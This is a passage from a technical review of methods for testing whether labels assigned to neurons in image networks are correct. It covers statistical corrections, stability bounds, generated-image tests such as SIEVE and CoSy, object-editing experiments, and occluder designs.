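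Splitting the images helps with both. Researchers can propose one name per neuron on the first half and test only that name on the second. This leaves 2,048 tests and makes the Bonferroni limit 1,200 times looser. Splitting also halves the number of images of each rare concept, which offsets some of the gain. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate images in any case, for the same reason that Concept Induction retests its labels on new images.

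With many images, the problem reverses, and even very weak links become statistically significant. On 50,000 images, a correlation of about 0.025 passes the strict Bonferroni limit, although the label accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the neuron's activation. To be accepted, a link therefore needs both a low p-value and a score high enough to matter.

### A test for neurons that respond to one concept

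*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tests each link for saliency and selectivity. Saliency is high if few other neurons are as strongly associated with the concept. Selectivity is high if the neuron has little association with the other concepts on the list. The paper develops the test on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, and uses diagnostic codes of emergency patients as the concepts, so it does not show how well the test works on image networks.

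The calculation starts with the mutual information between a concept's label and a neuron's activation, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the activation. For a given neuron and concept, let q be the fraction of neurons whose mutual information with that concept is at least as high as the given neuron's. The neuron's saliency for the concept is −log q. Its selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts. Saliency and selectivity each have their own p-value, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for testing both measures on every neuron-concept pair.

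Knauer and Rodner looked for the pair with the best combination of saliency and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks:

| Task | Concept | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospital admission | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

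Two of the four were significant. In practice, only selectivity can make a link significant in this test. The p-value for saliency is q, which can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of neurons, and the correction multiplies the p-value by more than that number. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge this loss of power, and also that the test assumes independent scores, though neurons share layers and diagnostic codes form a hierarchy.

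A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), replaced those assumptions with a permutation test. It applied the same shuffle of patients to all concepts, which preserves the overlap between codes, and used the less compute-intensive correction, based on the highest score. Fewer than 1% of neurons were both significantly salient and significantly selective. The best pairs also differed from those in the first study. For transfer to intensive care they involved mental disorders and depression, and neither malformations nor transport accidents appeared among the best pairs for any task. The two studies used different versions of TabPFN and defined saliency differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the change is still a reason not to rely on any one of these links.

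For images, filtering by selectivity would remove many links to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but it would also reject good links. If a concept list contains "dog", "pet" and "animal", a dog neuron is associated with all three, and its selectivity for "dog" may be little more than a third. Knauer and colleagues saw a related effect, with lower selectivity for their long lists of detailed codes than for their short list of broad ones.

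### What the mathematical guarantees cover

Yan and colleagues prove two results about naming neurons. The first concerns the difference between a score on the probing dataset and the score on the whole population of images from which it came. It assumes a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently from that population. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the concepts' measured scores are then within a margin r of their true ones. For accuracy on n images and a list of C concepts,

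r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

For the other scores, n counts only the images that are informative for that score. For IoU, these are the images that contain the concept or activate the neuron. For concept share, they are the images that activate the neuron, and for response rate, the images that contain the concept. The concept with the highest measured score has a true score at most 2r below the highest true score on the list.

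To see what this means in practice, take 50,000 images, 1,198 concepts, a δ of 5%, and the two simulated concepts from before, which appear in 5% and 0.1% of images. The margins, in percentage points, are:

| Score | Regular concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IoU | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Concept share | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Response rate | 4.6 | 33 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 4.8 | 33 |

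The margin for IoU is about as large as Network Dissection's cut-off of 4%, so the theorem can't confirm a link that only just passes. Accuracy has the smallest margin, but it failed both label checks, so measuring it precisely doesn't show whether the name is right. Halving any margin takes four times as many images. Each margin also covers only one neuron, and covering all 2,048 at once makes it about 31% wider.

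The second result concerns stability. Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the probing images, with repeats allowed, and name the neuron on each. They then add names to a set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the "desired" concept. It assumes that the desired concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least Δ.

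The strength of the guarantee depends on the gap. If every IoU is computed from 3,500 images, a gap of 10 points limits the chance of a wrong name in a single run to about 1 in 17,000. With a gap of 5 points, the same formula gives a limit above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

The proof has two problems. It treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unusual probing dataset biases every run in the same direction. Also, the printed bound shrinks as the set of names grows, reaching zero when the set covers all 100 runs, although a larger set can only be more likely to contain the right name. By the proof's argument, the bound should be the probability that fewer than 95 runs go wrong. This looks like a slip that is easy to repair. The first problem is more serious, so I would treat the sets as a useful measure of stability, not as a guarantee.

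As a measure of stability they are informative. The most frequent name appeared in this share of the runs, on average:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

A single run of Network Dissection on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, therefore gives a neuron a name that would often change with a different sample of images. Reporting the whole set of names from repeated runs can also recover missed links. For the neuron that responds to cats and car fronts, about half the runs might return "cat" and half "car", so the set would contain both. The extra runs add only modest computing time because all runs share their activations. In one test of CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took about 30% longer than one.

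### Significant links that are still false

A permutation test does not filter out spurious links, because it compares the real labels with random ones and a spurious link is not random. In the earlier example, the water neuron's correlation with "waterbird" is 0.9, which shuffled labels would not match in any realistic number of shuffles. Adding more images of the same kind only makes the p-value smaller. The stability test also misses the problem if "water" is not on the concept list, because it then returns "waterbird" nearly every time.

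Hidden objects have the same effect. If a simulator's labels include cars hidden behind trucks, the truck neuron from the earlier example has a correlation of 0.58 with "car". The extra labels check does not reveal this, because it adds false labels at random, whereas the labels for hidden cars fall exactly on the images that activate the neuron and so raise its score for "car". The theorems do not help either, because they take the labels as given and define the "desired" concept as the one with the highest score.

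Researchers can combine the permutation test with the earlier method of matching images by occluder if they shuffle the car labels separately among images with trucks and among images without them. Every shuffle then gives the truck neuron the same score as the original labels, so its p-value is 1.

Like matching, this test misses true links when two things always occur together. If mice and keyboards appear in exactly the same pictures, a neuron that really responds to mice gets a p-value of 1, the same as one that responds to keyboards.

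## Testing a link by changing the image

The water neuron passes every check so far when labeled "waterbird", because birds and water nearly always appear together in the pictures. Researchers can separate the two by changing the concept in a picture, keeping the rest the same, and measuring the activation. If they remove the bird and the activation doesn't change, the link is false, even if it scored well on the earlier checks.

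The hard part is keeping the rest of the image the same. New pictures of a concept are easy to generate, but each one also has a new background, lighting and style. Editing a real photograph keeps more of it fixed, but the edit can fail or leave traces that affect the neuron.

### Generated pictures of a concept

*CoSy* introduced the AUC test on which LINE did so well, to compare labels that no dataset covers. It also calculates the difference between the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control photographs.

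The researchers checked the test on the output neurons of ResNet-18, using pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL. The average AUC was 0.98 for pictures of a neuron's own class and 0.47 for pictures of randomly chosen classes. Since the same model generated both sets, these neurons evidently don't respond to a picture just because it is artificial.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made such a test part of the naming procedure itself. Their method, SIEVE, works like this:

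1. Run the probing dataset through the network and divide each neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. Keep the neuron if the ratio is above 10.
2. Take the 20 images that activate it most, crop each one to the most active region, and group similar crops together.
3. Score every concept on a list against each group with CLIP, and propose the two best.
4. Generate a set of pictures from each proposed concept with Stable Diffusion.
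5. Count the neuron as active on a generated picture if its activation is higher than on 99% of the probing images. The fraction of active pictures is the concept's activation rate.
6. Average the rates over all neurons and concepts, and discard every concept that falls below this average.

The activation rate is the response rate from earlier sections, measured on generated pictures. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron was active on 26% of the generated beard pictures and 98% of the coat pictures, so SIEVE treats the beard label as probably wrong. But 26% is still far above the rate for ordinary images, which is 1% by definition. The neuron may respond to curly hair, which some of the beards have.

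The grouping in step 2 can recover links that other methods miss, because cats and car fronts should end up in different groups, each with its own concepts and test. But step 1 can lose links. If a neuron responds to sky and most of the photographs show sky, its median activation is high, so the ratio is low and SIEVE drops the neuron before anyone proposes a name.

### Is the comparison with CLIP-Dissect fair?

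On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list. But SIEVE uses the activation rate to choose which concepts to keep, and the 86.3% is the average for only those concepts.

This would raise the average of any method. Suppose a method proposes 100 concepts, of which 60 have a rate of 90% and 40 have a rate of 20%. The average is 62%. After discarding everything below 62%, the average is 90%, although no label has improved. Ji and colleagues describe no such filter for the other methods. They did run SIEVE with some of its steps removed:

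| | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| All steps | 86.3% |
| No grouping of images | 81.5% |
| No filter on neurons | 77.9% |
| No filter on concepts | 72.9% |
| None of the three | 45.6% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |

Removing the concept filter cuts SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect roughly in half. The remaining lead still depends on the neuron filter, which leaves out the neurons that are hardest to name. Without either the filters or the grouping, SIEVE does worse than CLIP-Dissect.

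The correct names of the output neurons are known, so the two methods can be compared on them without using the activation rate. The average similarity between the proposed and correct names, as measured with CLIP, was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With a different concept list, CLIP-Dissect scored slightly higher. SIEVE's proposals are therefore probably about as good as CLIP-Dissect's, and its main contribution is to withhold the doubtful ones.

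Filtering is useful, but for a fairer measurement, researchers should apply the same filters to every method, report how many neurons and concepts remain, and measure those on a new set of generated images. Some concepts pass the filters by luck on the first set, and their rates will be lower on the second.

### Names that are too narrow

The pet neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues would be active on nearly every generated picture of a dog, so "dog" would get an activation rate close to 100%, as would "cat" and "pet". This weakness of the response rate is harder to notice with generated pictures, because each picture's only label is its prompt, and a set of dog pictures can't show that the neuron also responds to cats.

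The control photographs in CoSy hardly help distinguish "dog", "cat" and "pet". If 1% of them show pets, and the neuron responds equally to all pets and to nothing else, the AUC is 0.995 for all three concepts.

To catch the error, researchers also have to generate pictures of related concepts. For the label "dog", these might be cats, rabbits, wolves and empty dog baskets. If the neuron is also active on the cats and rabbits, the label is too narrow. If it is active on the empty baskets, the label may be wrong altogether.

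Pictures of empty baskets matter because an image generator tends to add an object's usual surroundings, such as the road under a car. The wording of the prompt affects how much of those surroundings appears. In CoSy, prompts for close-ups produced images most like those in a dataset of objects, while "photo of" worked better for a dataset of scenes. To separate a car from a road, researchers can ask for a car on a plain floor and a road with no cars, then check that the images match the prompts.

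### Weaker responses to generated pictures

A neuron may respond less to a generated car than to a photographed one, which would make a true link look false. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) looked for such differences in a network that recognises scenes. They had named its neurons by Concept Induction and confirmed 25 of the names. For each of 793 photographs, they generated two counterparts, one from a text prompt that listed the scene and its annotated objects, and the other by slightly changing the photograph.

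Of the 25 neurons, 16 had a lower average activation on the text-based pictures and 21 on the altered photographs. If there were no real difference, about half of the neurons would be lower by chance. If the neurons were also independent, 16 or more would be lower about 11% of the time, so the result for the text-based pictures is weak evidence of a difference. A result of 21 or more would be very unlikely.

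Comparing individual pairs is more informative. The researchers used photographs containing the object a neuron was named after, and compared the neuron's activation on each photograph and its counterpart. They left out pairs in which either activation was zero. They also compared the photographs with compressed and blurred copies to see whether poor image quality could explain the results.

| Counterpart | Pairs in which the original photograph activated the neuron more |
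|---|---|
| Generated from text | 66% |
| Generated from the photograph | 74% |
| JPEG compression | 48% |
| Mild blur | 51% |
| Medium blur | 57% |

Compression and mild blur made almost no difference, so they don't explain the weaker responses. Stronger blur explains at most part of them. The researchers also found weaker responses with another network, a second collection of scenes and a newer generator.

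The paper also reports more dramatic figures, but they are weaker evidence. When a photograph had brought a neuron to at least 80% of its highest activation, the text-based counterpart gave a lower activation in 96% of cases. But these photographs were chosen for their extreme activations, so nearly any other picture would give a lower one. Even compressing the photograph lowered the activation in 68% of these cases.

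It is also unclear whether the text-based pictures had the same content. Image generators often leave out some of the objects in a long list. The prompt, as printed, adds "interior" to the name of every scene, which doesn't fit outdoor scenes such as a snowy mountain.

CoSy, by contrast, found that output neurons across four networks responded slightly more to generated pictures of their class than to photographs of it. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt for a single object tends to produce a large, typical example, whereas Sen Sarma and colleagues asked for whole scenes with many objects. Researchers therefore need to check whether generated pictures weaken or strengthen responses for the specific neurons and prompts they use.

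A small shift in activations can greatly change the result of a test that uses a threshold. Suppose a neuron counts as active above 6, and its activations on ten photographs of its concept are 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6.5, 6.5, 5 and 4. The response rate is 80%. If generated pictures lower every activation by 1, the rate drops to 30%, and SIEVE would discard a true link. Before rejecting a link on this basis, researchers should test the neuron on a few real photographs of the concept.

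The problem grows when the generated pictures look very different from the network's training images. Ji and colleagues tested SIEVE on a network trained on satellite images, where the generated pictures had the wrong perspective and texture. SIEVE's average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's rate was also lower for the satellite network, at 43% compared with 57%.

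Controls can also go wrong if the generated pictures get processing that the control pictures don't. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the visual system of monkeys, researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled each generated picture and kept the version with the strongest predicted response. Picking the best of many versions raises the predicted response for any picture, so they put random photographs through the same procedure. This shows how much the picking contributes, but it does not control for the effects of generation itself. That would require random pictures that were also generated.

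A prompt such as "a photo of a car" usually produces an unobstructed view of the whole car, so a neuron can pass the test with an activation rate of 98% and still be inactive on every car that is half hidden. Testing partial visibility with generated images requires adding occluders, either in the prompt or by pasting them in afterwards. Pasting is better here because it lets the experimenter set how much of the car is visible.

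### Removing and replacing objects in photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of the neurons that LINE had named. They took real photographs that strongly activated each neuron, used an image-editing model to try to remove the named concept, and measured the activation again. The activation usually fell, but the model didn't always remove the concept. For one neuron, the removal failed in two of the six photographs they show. For another, most removals worked, but the activation rose in one of the six photographs.

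If the activation stays high after an edit, either the link is false or the edit failed to remove the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the edited pictures by hand. Their demonstration used neurons already strongly associated with their labels, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how many of LINE's labels would pass the test.

Removing an object can also change more of the image than intended. An editing model that deletes a car may also delete its shadow and redraw the road underneath. A useful control is to remove something else of similar size from the same photograph. If that lowers the activation just as much, the drop doesn't support the link to "car".

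Researchers can also test a link by inserting the object. A car neuron should become active when a car is added to a picture of a kitchen. Many such pictures could come from the dataset in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), which was built for work on context and fake images. Yang and colleagues took 97,722 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and replaced one object in each with a generated object from a category chosen at random from 80. If the replacement worked equally often for every category, each would appear in about 1,200 pictures. Three vision-language models gave matching labels for whether the new object suited its scene in 73,929 pictures, and 88% of those were labelled as unsuited.

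The dataset pairs each edited picture with its original, so it offers examples of both removing an object and inserting one. For a car neuron, researchers would select photographs in which Yang and colleagues replaced the only car with something else, and photographs without cars in which they replaced an object with a car. The first group needs photographs with a single car because they replaced only one object in each, and a second car would keep the neuron active.

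The dataset has two drawbacks for this use. The first is that the edit redraws a whole rectangle around the object, so a strip of road disappears along with the car. The second is that a detector decided which insertions had worked. When people checked 1,000 pictures, about 6% of the insertions the detector had accepted were wrong, and it had missed about a third of the good ones. The remaining pictures probably over-represent objects that are easy to recognise. COCOGlide, an older set of 512 COCO pictures, replaces objects with others of the same category. It could serve as a control, since a car neuron should respond about equally before and after one car replaces another.

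Some concepts have no clear "absent" version. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of pictures that differed, as far as possible, only in how strongly they expressed a sparse autoencoder feature. A language model that can read images described the feature from these pairs. The researchers then used an F1 score to measure how well the description predicted which other pictures activated the feature. For comparison, they gave the model real pictures, including randomly chosen ones that did not activate the feature.

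| Pictures, and the model that described them | Generated pairs | Real pictures with random contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Tissue samples, GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 68.4% |
| Satellite images, GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The pairs helped slightly with faces, where concepts such as glasses and hats are easy to remove, but only with one of the two language models. They made results worse on satellite images. Meissen and colleagues ask what the counterpart of "open water" would be. Replacing the water with land changes nearly every pixel, and replacing it with a field or a city gives two different comparisons. For such concepts, it makes little sense to speak of keeping the rest of the image fixed, and researchers may learn more from several replacements than from one.

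### Changing one property at a time

An object edit doesn't show which property of the object matters. MAIA is an automated agent that runs its own experiments on neurons, and *AnyBottle* (2026) contains a prompt that lists what the agent should vary. The agent should check whether a neuron needs the whole object or only one part, whether it responds to a texture regardless of the object, and whether it needs the surrounding scene. It can remove the colour from a picture, change the texture but keep the outline, or crop the picture to a single part. If a neuron labelled "zebra" stays active on a striped sofa, its label should be "stripes".

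Covering parts of the object is an easier way to find the part that matters. Researchers can slide a patch over a photograph of a car and record where it lowers the activation most. They should use several patches, such as a grey square, a piece of foliage and a cardboard box, because a neuron may respond to the patch itself. They should also cover equally large areas of the background, because foreign patches tend to lower activations a little wherever they are placed, as they did in experiments by Hesse and colleagues.

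If the activation falls whenever a patch covers the wheels, the neuron probably depends on the wheels. If it rises only when the patch shows foliage, that suggests the neuron responds to foliage. If every patch over the same spot raises the activation, the patches are probably covering something that suppresses it.

### Edits that follow the neuron's activation

The tests so far need a concept to start with. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, reversed the order by searching for an edit that changes the activation and then looking at what had changed. Their method uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. With a suitable sampling procedure, the starting noise and the text inputs completely determine the picture. The method has three stages:

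1. Find a starting noise and inputs that reproduce a given photograph.
2. Calculate how small changes to them would affect the neuron's activation, and adjust them to raise it. Repeat many times.
3. Do the same from the original photograph, but lower the activation.

To find neurons that respond to backgrounds, they also penalised changes to the main object. The search therefore maximises

activation − penalty for changed pixels in the object

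For the lower version, the activation has the opposite sign. An outline from a segmentation model marks which pixels belong to the object.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons that Singla and Feizi had marked as spurious for a class. For a neuron associated with fiddler crabs, raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. A neuron associated with prairie chickens had the same effect on dry grass. The animals themselves hardly changed. It would therefore be doubtful to link the first neuron to "fiddler crab", but "sand" is a good candidate. The earlier technique that Singla and Feizi used reached higher activations, but mostly by adding artificial patterns.

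The method can also show that a neuron's name is too broad. Four neurons in another network all seemed to respond to water. Augustin and colleagues generated images that maximised each neuron's activation and found that each responded strongly only to its own kind of water, so the name "water" fits all four but doesn't distinguish them.

These edits leave some doubt about what affects the neuron. The search may change several things at once, such as the sand, the light and the sharpness, and people tend to notice the one that is easiest to name. The penalty also stops the search from changing the crab, so the result shows that sand affects the neuron but doesn't rule out an effect from the crab. A simple follow-up would remove the crab and keep the sand, then place the crab on grass.

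### Probes that never saw the concept

*Probing the Probes* measured the effect of surroundings alone for 148 kinds of object, using probes on ResNet-50. Each probe is a classifier that multiplies every activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the sum exceeds a threshold.

They trained an ordinary probe for each concept on 50 pictures with it and 50 without. They then ran the probe on more pictures without the concept and collected 50 false positives. For "horse", these might be empty pastures. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other pictures without the concept, so its training data for "horse" contained no horses.

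On new pictures, half of which contained the concept, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weights of the two kinds of probe were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". So a probe can reach much of the usual accuracy by detecting things that tend to appear with an object.

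Changing the backgrounds confirmed that the ordinary probes depended on them. When the researchers put the objects in front of random backgrounds, the accuracy of these probes fell from 83% to 55%, while the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. No type of probe exceeded 61% on this test, so part of the larger fall may have come from the unnatural pictures, or from objects that were small compared with a distracting new background.

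These probes are weighted mixtures of many activations (directions in activation space), not single neurons. Each has far more weights than training pictures and can therefore easily fit whatever accompanies the concept. A single neuron can't be fitted this way after training, so the 74% does not estimate how often neuron labels are false. But the result shows that a probe can perform well on ordinary pictures without detecting the object at all.

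Collecting mistakes works for neurons too. For a neuron named "car", researchers can gather the pictures without cars that activate it most. If most of them show empty roads, "road" is the next concept to test.

### Crossing the object with the occluder

To separate the effect of an object from that of whatever hides it, researchers can make four versions of the same scene: the object alone, the object partly behind an occluder, the occluder alone, and neither. A simulator can render all four, and image-editing software can approximate them from a photograph.

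In the invented example below, the object is a car and the occluder is a hedge that hides the car's lower half, including the wheels. The last row has a frisbee as the occluder and uses the earlier neuron whose activation increases with long fur and decreases with a Leonberger's face.

| The neuron responds to | Object alone | Object partly hidden | Occluder alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
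| Cars | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Streets | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wheels | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long fur, unless it detects the face | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between "object alone" and "neither" is the effect of the object. This effect is zero for the hedge and street neurons, so the name "car" is false for both, even if it scored high on the dataset. The difference between "occluder alone" and "neither" is 8 for the hedge neuron and 0 for the street neuron, which responds to something that all four versions share. Researchers have to change the surroundings next to find out what that is.

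The car and wheel neurons both respond to the object alone, but the wheel neuron becomes inactive once the hedge covers the lower half. A neuron that needs most of a car in view could behave the same way. Covering the upper half instead distinguishes this neuron from the wheel neuron, which will then be fully active.

The dog's fur neuron is most active when the object is partly hidden, although the occluder has no effect by itself. Researchers can measure this with

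(partly hidden − occluder alone) − (object alone − neither)

which gives (3 − 0) − (0.5 − 0) = 2.5. For the car neuron, it is (4 − 0) − (8 − 0) = −4, since the hedge hides half of what it responds to. A positive value suggests that the occluder hides something that suppresses the neuron, but the neuron might also respond to the combination of a dog and a frisbee. Putting the frisbee beside the dog settles this. If the activation drops back to 0.5, what mattered was covering the face.

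In a fifth version, the occluder hides the object completely. Apart from shadows and reflections, this version should match the one with the occluder alone, so any difference in activation between the two comes from shadows, reflections or traces of editing. Effects of about that size in the other versions don't support a link.

One scene is not enough for the test, but 16 independent scenes can be. If the object had no effect, its presence would be equally likely to raise or lower the activation in any scene, so the chance of it raising the activation in all 16 would be 1 in 65,536. This meets the threshold of 1 in 40,960 set by a Bonferroni correction across 2,048 neurons with one proposed name each. The scenes have to differ, because 16 views of the same simulated street would repeat the same chance effect.

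Researchers should decide whether to accept a link mainly by measuring the effect of the object without the occluder in several kinds of surroundings. If they also required a full response to the partly hidden object, they would reject the car neuron, whose activation falls from 8 to 4. Requiring no response to the occluder would reject a true link whenever the neuron also responded to the occluder. A vehicle neuron would fail this second test with a truck in front of the car but pass with a hedge, so researchers should test each link with at least two unrelated occluders.
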